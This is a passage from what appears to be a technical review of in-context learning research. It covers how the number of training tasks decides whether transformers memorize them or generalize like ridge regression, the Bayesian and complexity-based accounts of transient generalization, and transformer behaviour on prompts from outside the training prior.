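*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports a similar test without noise. Noiseless examples from a new task rule out every listed vector, so the posterior is undefined. The paper instead uses the limit of small noise, which selects the listed vector with the smallest squared error. Transformers did about as well as this rule when trained on few tasks and better when trained on many.

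Raventós and colleagues tested for imprecise storage with a smoothed predictor that puts a Gaussian cloud around each listed vector. It fits one ridge regression per cloud, pulling each estimate towards the cloud's centre instead of towards zero, and averages the results. The network beat this predictor when there were 2¹³ or more tasks, so imprecise storage is still a possible explanation for shorter lists. The test covers only one kind of imprecision, in which every listed vector keeps its own cloud.

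### What moves the threshold

The threshold grows roughly in proportion to the dimension of the problem. Using a 12-layer network, Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. They doubled the prompt length and the noise variance along with the dimension, which kept the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the dimension, so the memorizing predictor falls further behind ridge regression on new tasks as the dimension increases. With 2²⁰ tasks, the network's distance from ridge regression hardly depended on the dimension.

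Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the network's weights during training, over three orders of magnitude, and the threshold fell each time. But above the threshold, networks with more weight decay were further from ridge regression, so regularization helps a network stop memorizing without making it a better approximation to the generalizing predictor.

Larger networks have a higher threshold, up to a point. The threshold for a 4-layer network with a width of 64 was between 2¹¹ and 2¹², and adding layers or width raised it. Widening the 8-layer network had no visible effect. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity limits memorization only in small networks.

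They also replaced the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The posterior mean is hard to compute for this prior, so they compared against another transformer, trained on unlimited tasks from the Laplace prior. The threshold again fell between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵. This suggests that networks approach the predictor for whatever prior generated the training tasks. The evidence is weaker than in the Gaussian case, because two transformers may share errors, and in 8 dimensions the Laplace predictor may not differ much from ridge regression.

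### The shape of the list

The newest paper in this setting, *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026), argues that the important property is how closely the list of training tasks resembles a Gaussian, rather than how many tasks it contains.

A short derivation shows why a list could pass for a Gaussian. Ridge regression's estimate is linear in the prompt's outputs, so consider any estimate ŵ = Ay, where the matrix A may depend on the inputs. Since y = Xw + ε, the error is ŵ − w = (AX − I)w + Aε. Averaged over the list and the noise, its squared length depends on the listed vectors only through the matrix C, the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ. The best choice is

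A = CXᵀ(XCXᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹,

which is exactly ridge regression when C is the identity matrix. A network whose answers are linear in the outputs therefore learns the same thing from such a list as from unlimited Gaussian tasks. Only answers that depend on the outputs in a more complicated way, as the memorizing predictor's do, can exploit the individual vectors.

In three dimensions, four vectors are enough, since (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) average to zero and have C = I. Turnbull and Simon used four tasks with these properties to train the last layer of a network whose other features were random and fixed. The network solved new tasks almost perfectly after enough training, and it did not memorize the four tasks even after a billion sequences.

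They then trained 12-layer transformers on lists of 256 tasks in 8 dimensions. All the lists had mean zero and C = I, and they differed mainly in their fourth cumulant, which measures departures from a Gaussian that don't show up in the mean or covariance. It is zero for a true Gaussian but not for a random sample of 256 vectors. Every network first came close to ridge regression. The network trained on an ordinary random sample then started to memorize. The network whose list had 30% of the usual fourth cumulant started later, and the one whose list had none stayed near ridge regression for the whole run. A list of 256 tasks is far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, so list length can't be the only factor.

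The comparison is not exact, because Turnbull and Simon used smaller inputs with the same noise variance, so their noise was eight times as large relative to the signal. Their theory also explains only part of the match with ridge regression. In their simplified model, the first generalizing term to be learned recovers on average L/(L + d + 1) of the true weights after L examples in d dimensions, which is 64% for 16 examples in 8 dimensions. A transformer that matches ridge regression at this length must have learned more than that term.

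The Laplace experiment could help decide between the accounts, because a network that used only the mean and covariance of its training tasks would approach ridge regression, while one that recovered the full generating prior would do better.

### A list of feature sets

In Panwar and colleagues' version of the problem, the list contains whole families of functions. Inputs have 10 coordinates, which give 55 degree-two products (45 of different coordinates and 10 squares). Each family is defined by 10 of these products, and each function in it weights them with its own Gaussian coefficients. There are about 29 billion possible families. Panwar and colleagues trained networks on fixed lists of 10 to 5,000 families and tested them on families inside and outside the list, with prompts of up to 124 examples.

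They used four references. Least squares on the correct 10 products is an oracle because it is given the correct family. Least squares on all 55 products works for any family but needs 55 examples, and Lasso on all 55 should need fewer because only 10 coefficients are non-zero. The fourth was a transformer trained on freshly drawn families, used as a stand-in for the Bayes-optimal predictor under the full distribution.

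With short lists, the networks did poorly on new families. As the list grew, their error on new families fell to the level of least squares on all 55 products, and eventually to that of Lasso and the stand-in transformer. Meanwhile, their error on listed families rose until the two errors were equal. With a list of 5,000 families, only about one in six million of those possible, the networks had moved away from the memorizing predictor.

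Whether the networks reached the generalizing predictor is a separate question. The functions have no noise, so 11 examples rule out every family except the correct one. From then on, the exact Bayes-optimal error is zero for both the list and the full distribution, and the two exact predictors differ only on shorter prompts. Finding the answer exactly requires checking 29 billion families for the full distribution but at most 5,000 for the list. A network at the level of Lasso is well short of both predictors, including the one for the list, which is easier to compute.

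### Markov chains and four reference predictors

A Markov chain adds another choice, because a predictor can use the order of the symbols or ignore it. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with four reference predictors on lists of 4 to 2,048 chains over 10 symbols. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) derived all four from one Bayesian formula. Each predictor's prior is either the list or the distribution that generated it, and its evidence is either how often each symbol occurs or how often each transition between symbols occurs.

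A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose the list contains two chains over the symbols A and B. One switches symbol with probability 0.9 at each step, and the other with probability 0.2. The prompt is A B A B A.

| Predictor | Calculation | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing, symbol counts | (2 + 1)/(5 + 2) | 0.43 |
| Generalizing, transition counts | (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) | 0.75 |
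| Memorizing, symbol counts | Both chains equally likely: (0.9 + 0.2)/2 | 0.55 |
| Memorizing, transition counts | First chain 410 times as likely as the second | 0.90 |

The two predictors that use symbol counts discard information, so neither is Bayes-optimal for the full prompt. Of the other two, the memorizing predictor has the lower loss on listed chains. Gibson and colleagues calculate that, with 128 chains, it comes close to its best performance after about 100 symbols. The generalizing predictor must estimate 90 free probabilities, which adds roughly 90/(2n) nats to its loss per prediction after n symbols, or about 0.18 nats at n = 256. It catches up with the memorizing predictor only after about 10,000 symbols.

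Park and colleagues trained 2-layer transformers and measured how far their predictions were from the true transition probabilities. Early in training, the error on new chains fell slowly as the list grew to 2⁶ chains and then dropped abruptly. With longer lists, the networks did almost equally well on new and listed chains. Two tests showed which predictor a network resembled. The first was shuffling the prompt, which hurts only a network that uses transitions. The second compared the network's predictions with the listed chains and with an equally long list of other chains. A network that relies on the list gives predictions closer to the listed chains.

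They also found that a memorizing predictor does worse on new chains as the prompt gets longer. A longer prompt concentrates the posterior on a single listed chain, and with 10 symbols, even the listed chain closest to a new one is usually a worse guess than the average of the whole list.

At equal total computation, a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it generalized. With only two symbols, even 2¹¹ chains did not produce a generalizing network. Park and colleagues attribute this to how easily a network can store such simple chains. But a two-symbol chain has only two free probabilities, so 2¹¹ chains cover the possibilities more finely than a predictor can distinguish from a 400-symbol prompt. The memorizing and generalizing predictors then give nearly the same answers, so the distinction between them matters little here.

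Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in a similar network. With fewer than about 94 chains, it never used the generalizing predictor based on transition counts. Near 94 chains, some runs generalized early and others never did, depending on their random starting weights. They estimated that above about 7,000 chains, a network that generalizes would never go on to memorize, however long it trained. This second threshold resembles the one in regression, but they extrapolated it from shorter lists of chains, and another method gave about 5,000.

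The two thresholds seem to have different causes. Slowing down only the part of the network that learns to generalize roughly doubled the lower threshold, and giving the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorization, raised it about tenfold. Gibson and colleagues conclude that a race between memorizing and generalizing sets the lower threshold, and they attribute the upper one to the network's limited capacity to store and look up transition probabilities. In a simplified model of the memorizing network, removing one hidden layer from the lookup part cut the corresponding threshold by a factor of ten.

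They could also see a memorizing network using the list internally. The network condenses the prompt into a single vector, and when they replaced this vector with one from a different chain's sequence, the network predicted according to that chain.

### In what sense the networks are non-Bayesian

The networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on long lists are "non-Bayesian" relative to the training list, since their training loss is measurably higher than the memorizing predictor's, but the label is wrong relative to the generating prior. Park and colleagues similarly point out that the memorizing and generalizing predictors for their chains are both Bayesian, with different priors.

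However, calling the networks Bayesian for the generating prior does not explain why those above the threshold predict like ridge regression even on listed tasks, although they have seen each vector in thousands of sequences. A predictor whose prior gives probability 1/2 to the list and 1/2 to the Gaussian is also Bayesian. With 2¹⁵ tasks and 15 examples, the evidence typically favours the list by roughly 100 to 1 when the task is on it, and the Gaussian by thousands to one when it is not. This predictor would therefore have almost the memorizing predictor's error on listed tasks and almost ridge regression's on new ones.

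Networks trained on lists of intermediate length don't fit this mixed prior either, if Wurgaft and colleagues are right that they blend the two predictors in proportions set by training. Under the mixed prior, the proportions would depend on the prompt and shift towards the list or the Gaussian with almost every example.

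## Why the model moves between the two priors during training

When a network is trained on a task list of intermediate length, its prior changes during training. For a while it predicts almost like ridge regression, even on tasks outside the list. With more training it moves towards the memorizing predictor and gets worse on new tasks, which researchers call *transient generalization*. The memorizing predictor has the lower training loss from the start, so an explanation has to cover both why the network approaches ridge regression at all and why it later moves away.

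### When the generalizing phase ends

Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on noisy linear regression in 8 dimensions and tracked their loss on new Gaussian tasks throughout training. The outcome depended on the number of listed tasks.

| Listed tasks | Loss on new tasks as training proceeds |
|---|---|
| 2¹ to 2³ | Stays high |
| 2⁴ to 2⁶ | Falls part of the way towards ridge regression's loss |
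| 2⁷ to 2¹¹ | Falls to ridge regression's loss, then rises |
| 2¹² or more | Falls to ridge regression's loss and stays there |

In the third group, the network did as well on new tasks as on listed ones when its loss was lowest. Panwar and colleagues call the later rise in loss "forgetting". They found that it was stronger in higher dimensions and that changing the training settings made little difference.

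Raventós and colleagues trained a small network, with 4 layers and a width of 64, for 2 million steps of 512 sequences each and measured when it came closest to ridge regression. For lists of up to 2¹⁰ tasks, this time grew in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so doubling the list multiplied the time by about 1.4. For longer lists, the network was still getting closer to ridge regression when training ended, although under this scaling the time should less than double between 2¹⁰ and 2¹² tasks. The scaling therefore stopped holding slightly below this network's task-diversity threshold, which was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Raventós and colleagues conclude that networks above the threshold learn in a different way and are not merely undertrained.

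The exponent 0.47 probably does not hold for other training set-ups. Carroll and colleagues trained a wider network with 2 layers and 2.65 million weights, and its loss on new tasks was lowest after 2,570 steps with 16 tasks and after 29,700 steps with 256. With sixteen times as many tasks, the minimum came after about twelve times as many steps, which is close to proportional growth. Both groups also raised the learning rate gradually over a large part of training, so a step late in that phase changes the weights more than an early one. The exponent may partly depend on that schedule.

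Carroll and colleagues also recorded the predictions of all their networks on the same 512 prompts at about 2,200 points in training, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these predictions varied most. The second direction matched the difference between ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, although neither predictor was part of the analysis. The predictions of networks trained on short lists of tasks moved straight to the memorizing predictor, while those of networks with intermediate lists curved towards ridge regression first. With 362 tasks or more, the predictions moved to ridge regression and stayed there. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis can produce turning points from pure random drift, but they trust these ones because the loss on new tasks changed direction at the same time.

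### The network as a weighted average

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the network at every stage of training as a blend of the two exact predictors:

prediction = p × (memorizing prediction) + (1 − p) × (generalizing prediction).

The weight p is the same for every prompt. It depends only on the number of training steps N and the number of tasks M, through the log odds η of memorizing over generalizing:

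p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

The log odds equal an evidence term minus a complexity term. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the evidence term after N sequences would be N × ΔL, where ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the listed tasks minus the memorizing predictor's.

A neural network learns less from each sequence than an ideal learner would. Its loss usually approaches a final value along a power law, with an excess of roughly A/n^α after n steps, where A and α are constants. Wurgaft and colleagues sum this excess over N steps, which gives a quantity proportional to N^(1−α) when α is below 1. They treat γN^(1−α), where γ is another constant, as the effective number of sequences, so the evidence grows more and more slowly as training continues.

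The complexity term comes from a prior that favours simple predictors. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a predictor, its prior probability is proportional to 2^(−K^β), where the exponent β adjusts the penalty to how hard the predictor is for a transformer to implement. Together, the two terms give

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

The length of the shortest program can't be computed in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by compression. For each predictor, they take the Python code without comments, add any stored numbers it needs, such as the table of listed weight vectors, and run four standard compression programs on the result. The size of the smallest output is their estimate of K. They obtain ΔL by running both predictors on the listed tasks. They fit the remaining parameters, α, β and γ, to the trained networks' predictions.

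### A case in which the odds change sign

As an invented example, let α = 0.5, β = 0.25, γ = 1 and ΔL = 0.02, and suppose the memorizing predictor compresses to 20,736 bits and the generalizing one to 2,401 bits. Raised to the power β, these sizes become 12 and 7, so the prior odds against memorizing are 2¹²⁻⁷ = 32 to 1 and the complexity term is 5 × ln 2 ≈ 3.47. The evidence term is 0.02 × √N.

Suppose also that the memorizing predictor answers 1.0 to some prompt and the generalizing predictor answers 0.6.

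| Training steps | Evidence term | Log odds | Weight on memorizing | Blended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3.47 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | −1.47 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 30,000 | 3.46 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 6.32 | 2.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The odds change sign at about 30,000 steps. In general, this happens when the evidence term equals the complexity term:

N* = (complexity term / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

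If the list is four times as long and the memorizing predictor compresses to about four times as many bits, the complexity term rises to 6.91. That alone would move the transition to about 119,000 steps, four times as late. But a longer list also narrows the difference in loss between the predictors. If ΔL halves to 0.01, the transition moves to about 478,000 steps, 16 times as late as with the original list. Using the constants they fitted, Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the transition time also grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks in the real networks.

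### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, an urn task and a classification task. In the urn task, each urn holds balls of 8 to 16 types in unknown proportions, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. They varied the dimension, the prompt length and the width of the feed-forward layers, which gave 72 maps of network behaviour. Each map covers 11 training runs, with lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks, at many points in training. They fitted the formula to 80% of the combinations of list length and training step in each map and tested it on the other 20%.

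In regression, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions (mean R² = 0.97). The other two settings gave similarly high scores on other measures. Removing any of the three constants made the fit worse. Without α, the formula predicts that the networks memorize far too quickly, and without β it penalizes complexity too heavily. An earlier method from some of the same researchers fitted a separate blending weight for each combination of list length and training step, which would take more than 900 weights for many of these maps.

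An R² of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it seems, because in 8 dimensions the two predictors differ mostly on the first eight or so examples. By a rough calculation, a formula that used the wrong predictor throughout would still reach an R² of about 0.95 on prompts with 64 examples, and just under 0.8 on prompts with 16. Wurgaft and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, using each network's *relative distance*, which is 0 when the network's predictions match the generalizing predictor and 1 when they match the memorizing one. The correlation between this score and the formula's weight p was 0.98 or higher in all three settings, although they had not fitted the formula to the relative distances.

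The formula does not cover early training. Since p can only rise with N, the formula puts the network closest to the generalizing predictor at step zero, when it has learned nothing. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only once the network's predictions are close to some blend of the two predictors, and they chose the cutoff by rule of thumb. The formula cannot explain the time of closest approach that Raventós and colleagues measured. It does not conflict with their exponent of 0.47, because the transition time N* is a different moment, when the network is halfway between the two predictors.

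The hardest test was to predict transitions that come too late to appear in most runs, which lasted 100,000 steps. Wurgaft and colleagues extended the urn experiment to 2 million steps for 256 urns and to 10 million for 512. Both networks eventually crossed the halfway point. The transition time grew faster than the number of urns, as predicted, but both transitions came later than the formula predicted. A network that seems to have settled on the generalizing predictor after 100,000 steps can therefore still be moving away from it.

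Another mismatch is that the formula implies p approaches 1 at the end of the transition, but with a constant learning rate the networks often levelled off before they reached the memorizing predictor. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some of them closer to the predicted path, but not reliably. In regression, it worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to rise to its peak and failed when it took 5,000.

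### Objections to measuring complexity by compression

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a compressed Python file may be a poor measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to learn. They leave out the library functions that both predictors call, such as matrix operations, although some of these may be much easier for a transformer than others. The constant β can rescale the penalty, but it cannot correct a wrong ranking of two predictors.

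In the classification task, the network sees noisy items with labels and must label one more noisy copy of an item already in the prompt. The generalizing predictor finds the matching item in the prompt and copies its label, whereas the memorizing predictor ignores the prompt and recalls the label from training. When the items had 16 dimensions and the list was short, the two predictors had nearly the same loss, so the evidence term was small. Their code also compressed to about the same size. The formula therefore predicted little preference for memorizing, yet the trained networks were very close to the memorizing predictor. Apparently a transformer learns to store a few labels much more easily than it learns to copy from the prompt.

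Wurgaft and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying the estimated code size of the generalizing predictor by five in the three 16-dimensional conditions. The fit improved, but the formula still gave memorizing too little weight for some short lists. The multiplier is in effect a fourth constant, chosen by hand after seeing the result, so the good fit in those conditions is not evidence for the compression measure.

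Turnbull and Simon's lists of 256 regression tasks raise a different problem. The network memorized an ordinary random list but not one with no fourth cumulant, although the two lists compress to about the same size. The second list also contains each vector's negative, so half the vectors are enough to describe it. By that measure it is simpler and should be memorized sooner. The loss term is unlikely to explain the difference, because the memorizing predictor can identify the right vector after a few examples on either list. Nobody has fitted the formula to these lists, but a complexity measure that depends mainly on the number of stored tasks seems unable to account for the effect.

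### Measuring the complexity of the trained network

Carroll and colleagues measure the complexity of the network itself. In their account, the penalty after n training samples is λ × log n, where λ is the *local learning coefficient*. To estimate λ, they start at the trained weights, take random steps nearby with a pull towards low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average. If many changes to the weights leave the predictions unchanged, the loss rises little and λ is small, which means the network uses few effective parameters, however many weights it has.

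Suppose the ridge solution's loss is higher by 0.01 and its λ is lower by 20. The posterior over weights favors the ridge solution until 0.01 × n exceeds 20 × log n, which happens at about 20,000 samples. If the difference in loss halves, the transition comes at about 43,000 samples, slightly more than twice as late. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, halving ΔL with α = 0.5 delays the transition fourfold. The two formulas therefore predict different delays as the loss difference shrinks, but Carroll and colleagues do not equate n with the number of sequences in gradient descent, so they use their own formula only to predict which solution comes first.

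The measurements partly support this account. Networks with short lists, which end up memorizing, had a lower λ than networks that learned ridge regression. In the memorizing networks, λ rose with list length and exceeded the ridge value at about the length where transient generalization begins, as the theory requires.

But λ stopped rising once the list had more than 32 tasks, even though a longer list should take more parameters to store. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their networks may not have fully learned the memorizing predictor. Some of the estimates for short lists also had not converged when sampling ended.

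The larger limitation is that λ is a property of a network's weights, so Carroll and colleagues can compute it only for a network that has learned to imitate the memorizing predictor, not for the exact predictor itself. With long lists no network learns to imitate it, so the measurement is missing in the cases where the theory has to explain why networks stay with ridge regression. Compression assigns a number to both predictors at any list length, but that number does not depend on the network.

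When Carroll and colleagues tracked λ during training, it jumped near the time of closest approach for some lists, as expected from a switch to a more complex solution. For longer intermediate lists the jump was faint or absent. A general fall in λ, which affected nearly all their networks, may have hidden it, since the two would have coincided in those runs.

### Generalizing as unfinished memorizing

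Turnbull and Simon explain transient generalization without comparing the odds of two predictors. They analyse kernel regression, which learns a weighted sum of fixed features. Theory can predict the order in which it learns, and on this problem it learns polynomials of the numbers in the prompt, starting with the simplest.

The memorizing predictor can be split into such polynomials. The first piece applies the average of the listed weight vectors to the new input. The next important piece multiplies the new input by the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples, a crude regression estimate that works for any task. Adding it brings the model close to ridge regression. Later pieces depend on finer statistics of the list and move the prediction towards individual listed tasks. A model that learns the pieces in this order generalizes before it memorizes, even though it only ever reduces its training loss.

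They confirmed this order in networks with fixed random features, trained on regression in 4 dimensions. The error on new tasks fell below the memorizing predictor's after 10⁵ to 10⁶ sequences and rose again after about 10⁷. Unlike Wurgaft and colleagues, they fitted nothing to the training curves.

This account explains why the network approaches ridge regression instead of some other imperfect solution, which the loss-complexity accounts leave to a simplicity measure. A model that has learned only the mean and covariance of its tasks treats them as Gaussian, which leads it toward ridge regression. However, the theory applies to linear regression with Gaussian inputs and to models that do not learn their own features. Transformers come much closer to ridge regression than the theory's first generalizing piece does, so for them the theory gives the order of events but not a full description.

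### Does a network above the threshold ever memorize?

The accounts conflict with the evidence from Raventós and colleagues about long task lists. Above the threshold, their small networks moved closer to ridge regression throughout 2 million training steps, with learning curves resembling those of a network trained on unlimited tasks. Training four times as long did not move the threshold. Raventós and colleagues therefore expect more training to bring such networks closer to ridge regression.

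Wurgaft and colleagues say this claim is refuted. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network approached ridge regression throughout 100,000 steps, but it approached the memorizing predictor faster, so the relative distance rose. They expect the network to move away from ridge regression eventually, perhaps after a very long time.

Both sets of measurements can be correct. For example, suppose predictions are points on a plane, with the memorizing predictor 4 units to the right of ridge regression. Early in training, a network is 0.1 units along the line between them and 1.5 units off to the side, because it still makes errors unrelated to either predictor. Later it is 0.8 units along the line and 0.5 units off to the side. Its distance to ridge regression has fallen from 1.50 to 0.94 and its distance to the memorizing predictor from 4.18 to 3.24, while the relative distance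 has risen from 0.17 to 0.21. The network has started to memorize even though it is closer to ridge regression. Once the sideways error is small, further movement toward the memorizing predictor must increase the distance to ridge regression.

The regression evidence of Wurgaft and colleagues is weak for task lists above the threshold. Their runs used about 13 million sequences, compared with about a billion in the long runs of Raventós and colleagues. Lists of 256 and 512 tasks are well below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, so both groups would expect networks trained on them to memorize with enough training. The two long urn runs are better evidence that a network that looks stable can later start memorizing, but the urn task is simpler than regression.

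The long runs of Raventós and colleagues have a weakness too. They lowered the learning rate over the second half of training, which usually removes random errors from the weights. Removing them would reduce the sideways error and the distance to ridge regression even if the network were also drifting slowly towards memorizing. They caution that finite runs with a falling learning rate cannot show what happens in the limit.

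The table of closest approaches in Carroll and colleagues gives weak evidence of such a drift. With 1,024 tasks or more, the loss on new tasks was lowest near the end of the 150,000 training steps. With 362 to 724 tasks, which they also count as above the threshold, it was lowest between 28,000 and 40,000 steps. The networks in this second group were slightly better at new tasks then than at the end of training, though the curves may be so flat that noise determined where the minimum fell.

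Besides limited capacity and too little training, Carroll and colleagues consider two reasons why a network might stay with ridge regression. The network may lose its ability to change. In an earlier experiment on a similar network, many internal weights collapsed to zero late in training, which could lock in the solution the network had by then. Alternatively, gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian trade-off between loss and complexity. Limited capacity seems unlikely to be the cause in a network with 2.65 million weights and a few hundred tasks.

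Wurgaft and colleagues also suggest that the transition time can become practically infinite when the list is so long that the two predictors agree. That cannot explain the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' larger network, because at 2¹⁵ tasks the two predictors still differ considerably on listed tasks. If Wurgaft and colleagues' formula holds there, the delay must come mostly from the complexity term.

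### The run that would decide it

A decisive experiment would train the small network on 2¹² tasks, just above its threshold, for perhaps 20 million steps instead of 2 million. The network would train at a constant learning rate, and copies made at intervals would train at a lower rate before being measured. This would separate real drift from the effect of the learning-rate schedule.

The measure should ignore errors unrelated to memorizing. On prompts from listed tasks, one can subtract ridge regression's prediction from both the network's prediction and the memorizing prediction, then fit the first difference as a multiple of the second. The fitted multiple is how far the network's prediction lies from ridge regression's toward the memorizing one, as a fraction of the distance between them. In the example on the plane, it rises from 0.025 to 0.2. For an exact blend of the two predictions,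 it equals p. A second network, trained on unlimited tasks with the same schedule and tested on the same prompts, would provide the baseline.

If the multiple keeps rising above the baseline, Wurgaft and colleagues are right that the network is slowly memorizing. If it stays at the baseline while the other errors shrink, Raventós and colleagues are right about networks of this size, at least for that length of training. A rise that stops early would fit neither account and would resemble the plateaus that the constant learning rate produced in the urn and regression runs.

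No single run can prove that a network will never memorize, so the transition times of several lists just below the threshold matter as well. In Markov-chain experiments, Gibson and colleagues found that the generalizing phase lasts longer as the number of chains K approaches an upper threshold K₂, in proportion to about 1/(K₂ − K)². If K₂ were 7,000, for example, the phase would last 4 times as long with 5,000 chains as with 3,000, and 16 times as long with 6,000. At K₂ it would never end. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues instead gives a finite transition time for every list on which memorizing has the lower loss. In regression, a transition time that rises sharply at a particular list length would favour a true threshold, while one that keeps growing smoothly past that length would favour slow memorizing.

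## Prompts from outside the training prior

Researchers have tested transformers on new tasks from the training prior and on prompts that this prior rarely or never produces. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the prior can be badly wrong on such unusual prompts, so researchers can check whether transformers make the same mistakes.

A prompt can differ from the training prompts in four ways. Its task may be improbable but possible under the prior, in which case the Bayes-optimal predictor still identifies it after enough examples. Its task may have zero prior probability, in which case the predictor never identifies it. Its inputs may come from a new distribution, which does not change the Bayes formula for regression because the posterior conditions on the inputs. Or it may be longer than any training prompt, in which case the predictor keeps updating. Failures on new inputs or longer prompts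 therefore come from the network, while failures on tasks with zero prior probability may come from the prior.

### Exact Bayes on an impossible task

Suppose the prior contains only two slopes, 1 and −1, with equal probability, and the outputs have noise of variance 1. The true slope is 0.5. The log odds of slope 1 over slope −1 are

Σ [(yᵢ + xᵢ)² − (yᵢ − xᵢ)²] / 2 = 2 Σ xᵢyᵢ.

Since yᵢ is 0.5xᵢ plus noise, each example adds xᵢ² on average. The probability of slope 1 approaches 1, and the excess error at a new input x approaches (x − 0.5x)² = 0.25x², which more examples cannot reduce. The table shows the case where every example happens to be (1, 0.5).

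| Examples | Probability of slope 1 | Predicted slope | Excess error at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

After one example the average of the two slopes is almost right by luck. Further evidence then destroys the average.

In general, the posterior settles on the task allowed by the prior that has the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and the odds in favor of that task grow exponentially with the number of observations. Müller and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a prior that allows only biases of 0.3 and 0.6. The Bayes predictor gives a 0.498 probability of heads on the next toss after 5 heads in 10 tosses, and 0.5996 after 50 heads in 100.

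### Improbable tasks and the tails of the prior

A Gaussian prior rules out no task, but its posterior can be slow to move toward an extreme one. Suppose a single weight has a standard normal prior, the noise has variance 1, and the true weight is 10. If every example has input 1 and output 10, the posterior mean after n examples is 10n/(n + 1), which is 5 after one example and 9.1 after ten. Under a Student-t prior with 3 degrees of freedom and the same variance, the posterior mean is already about 9.6 after one example, because the prior's much heavier tails put more probability on extreme weights.

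Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, derive a general version of this effect. They bound how far the posterior is from the true task θ* after T examples, and the main term is proportional to

log(1/π(θ*)) / T,

where π is the prior density. For the weight of 10, the logarithm is 50.9 under the Gaussian and 9.7 under the Student-t, so by this term the Gaussian needs about five times as many examples. Where the density is zero, their refined bound no longer goes to zero.

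Azizian and Hasan then trained transformers on linear regression with Student-t priors of equal variance and different tails, and tested them on tasks centred further and further from zero. With unlimited training tasks, light tails gave the lowest error for small shifts and heavy tails for large ones. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage, as a second theorem predicts, because a finite sample represents rare extreme tasks poorly. They plot the lowest error over all prompt lengths, which is a lenient score, but report that the average error and the error at full length behaved similarly.

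The Bayes-optimal predictor for a prior can also do well on a task that the prior never produces, provided that some task it does produce generates nearly the same data. In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) study this in a problem where the predictor must estimate the hidden rates of n Poisson counts, with each rate drawn from an unknown distribution G. For training, they draw G at random as a handful of points with random positions and weights. They prove that for every G on the same bounded range, including smooth ones, the Bayes-optimal predictor for this prior comes within roughly 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, of an oracle that knows G. Their transformer, trained on 512 counts at a time, also beat a strong classical method on two other families of G.

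Garg and colleagues tested their Gaussian regression network on improbable tasks by multiplying the weight vectors by a constant. A factor of 3 raises the squared length from 20 to about 180. A training vector is at least that long with a probability of about 10⁻²⁷, so none of the 32 million came close to that length. Least squares, the Bayes-optimal predictor here, still has no error after 20 noiseless examples. The next table gives the network's error after 40 examples, which is 0.0006 at the original scale.

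| Factor | Weights scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

The network handles unusual weights well up to a factor of 2, staying close to the exact answer even in a region where it had no training tasks, but it loses accuracy at a factor of 3.

### New inputs

Scaling the inputs increases the network's error far more. The prior cannot explain this, because least squares is exact at every scale. The network has learned a calculation that works only for inputs of the usual size. Scaling the inputs also scales the outputs, so the input and output positions in the prompt both contain numbers of unusual size.

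Garg and colleagues found that the network lost less accuracy when they changed the direction of the inputs but kept their typical size. When all examples shared one pattern of signs and the new input had another, the error was 0.062 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40, compared with 0.02 and 0.0006 on ordinary prompts. When the inputs were confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace, the error was 0.036 after 10 examples, 0.0014 after 20 and 0.00057 after 40. This is good evidence that the network learned a general procedure, because between 10 and 20 examples these inputs are linearly dependent in a way that training prompts of that length never are. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the network matched least squares for the first 10 examples, and then its error stopped falling.

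Müller and colleagues show that training does little to determine a network's predictions on inputs outside the training distribution. They trained 100 small feed-forward networks on only two points, with output 0 at input 0 and output 1 at input 1. All 100 fitted both points, but their predictions between the points varied with the random starting weights. Adding a little noise to the training inputs made the predictions there much more consistent. Bayes' rule does not favour any of the 100 networks' original predictions between the points, because the training distribution gives those inputs zero probability.

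### Transformers that share the prior's mistakes

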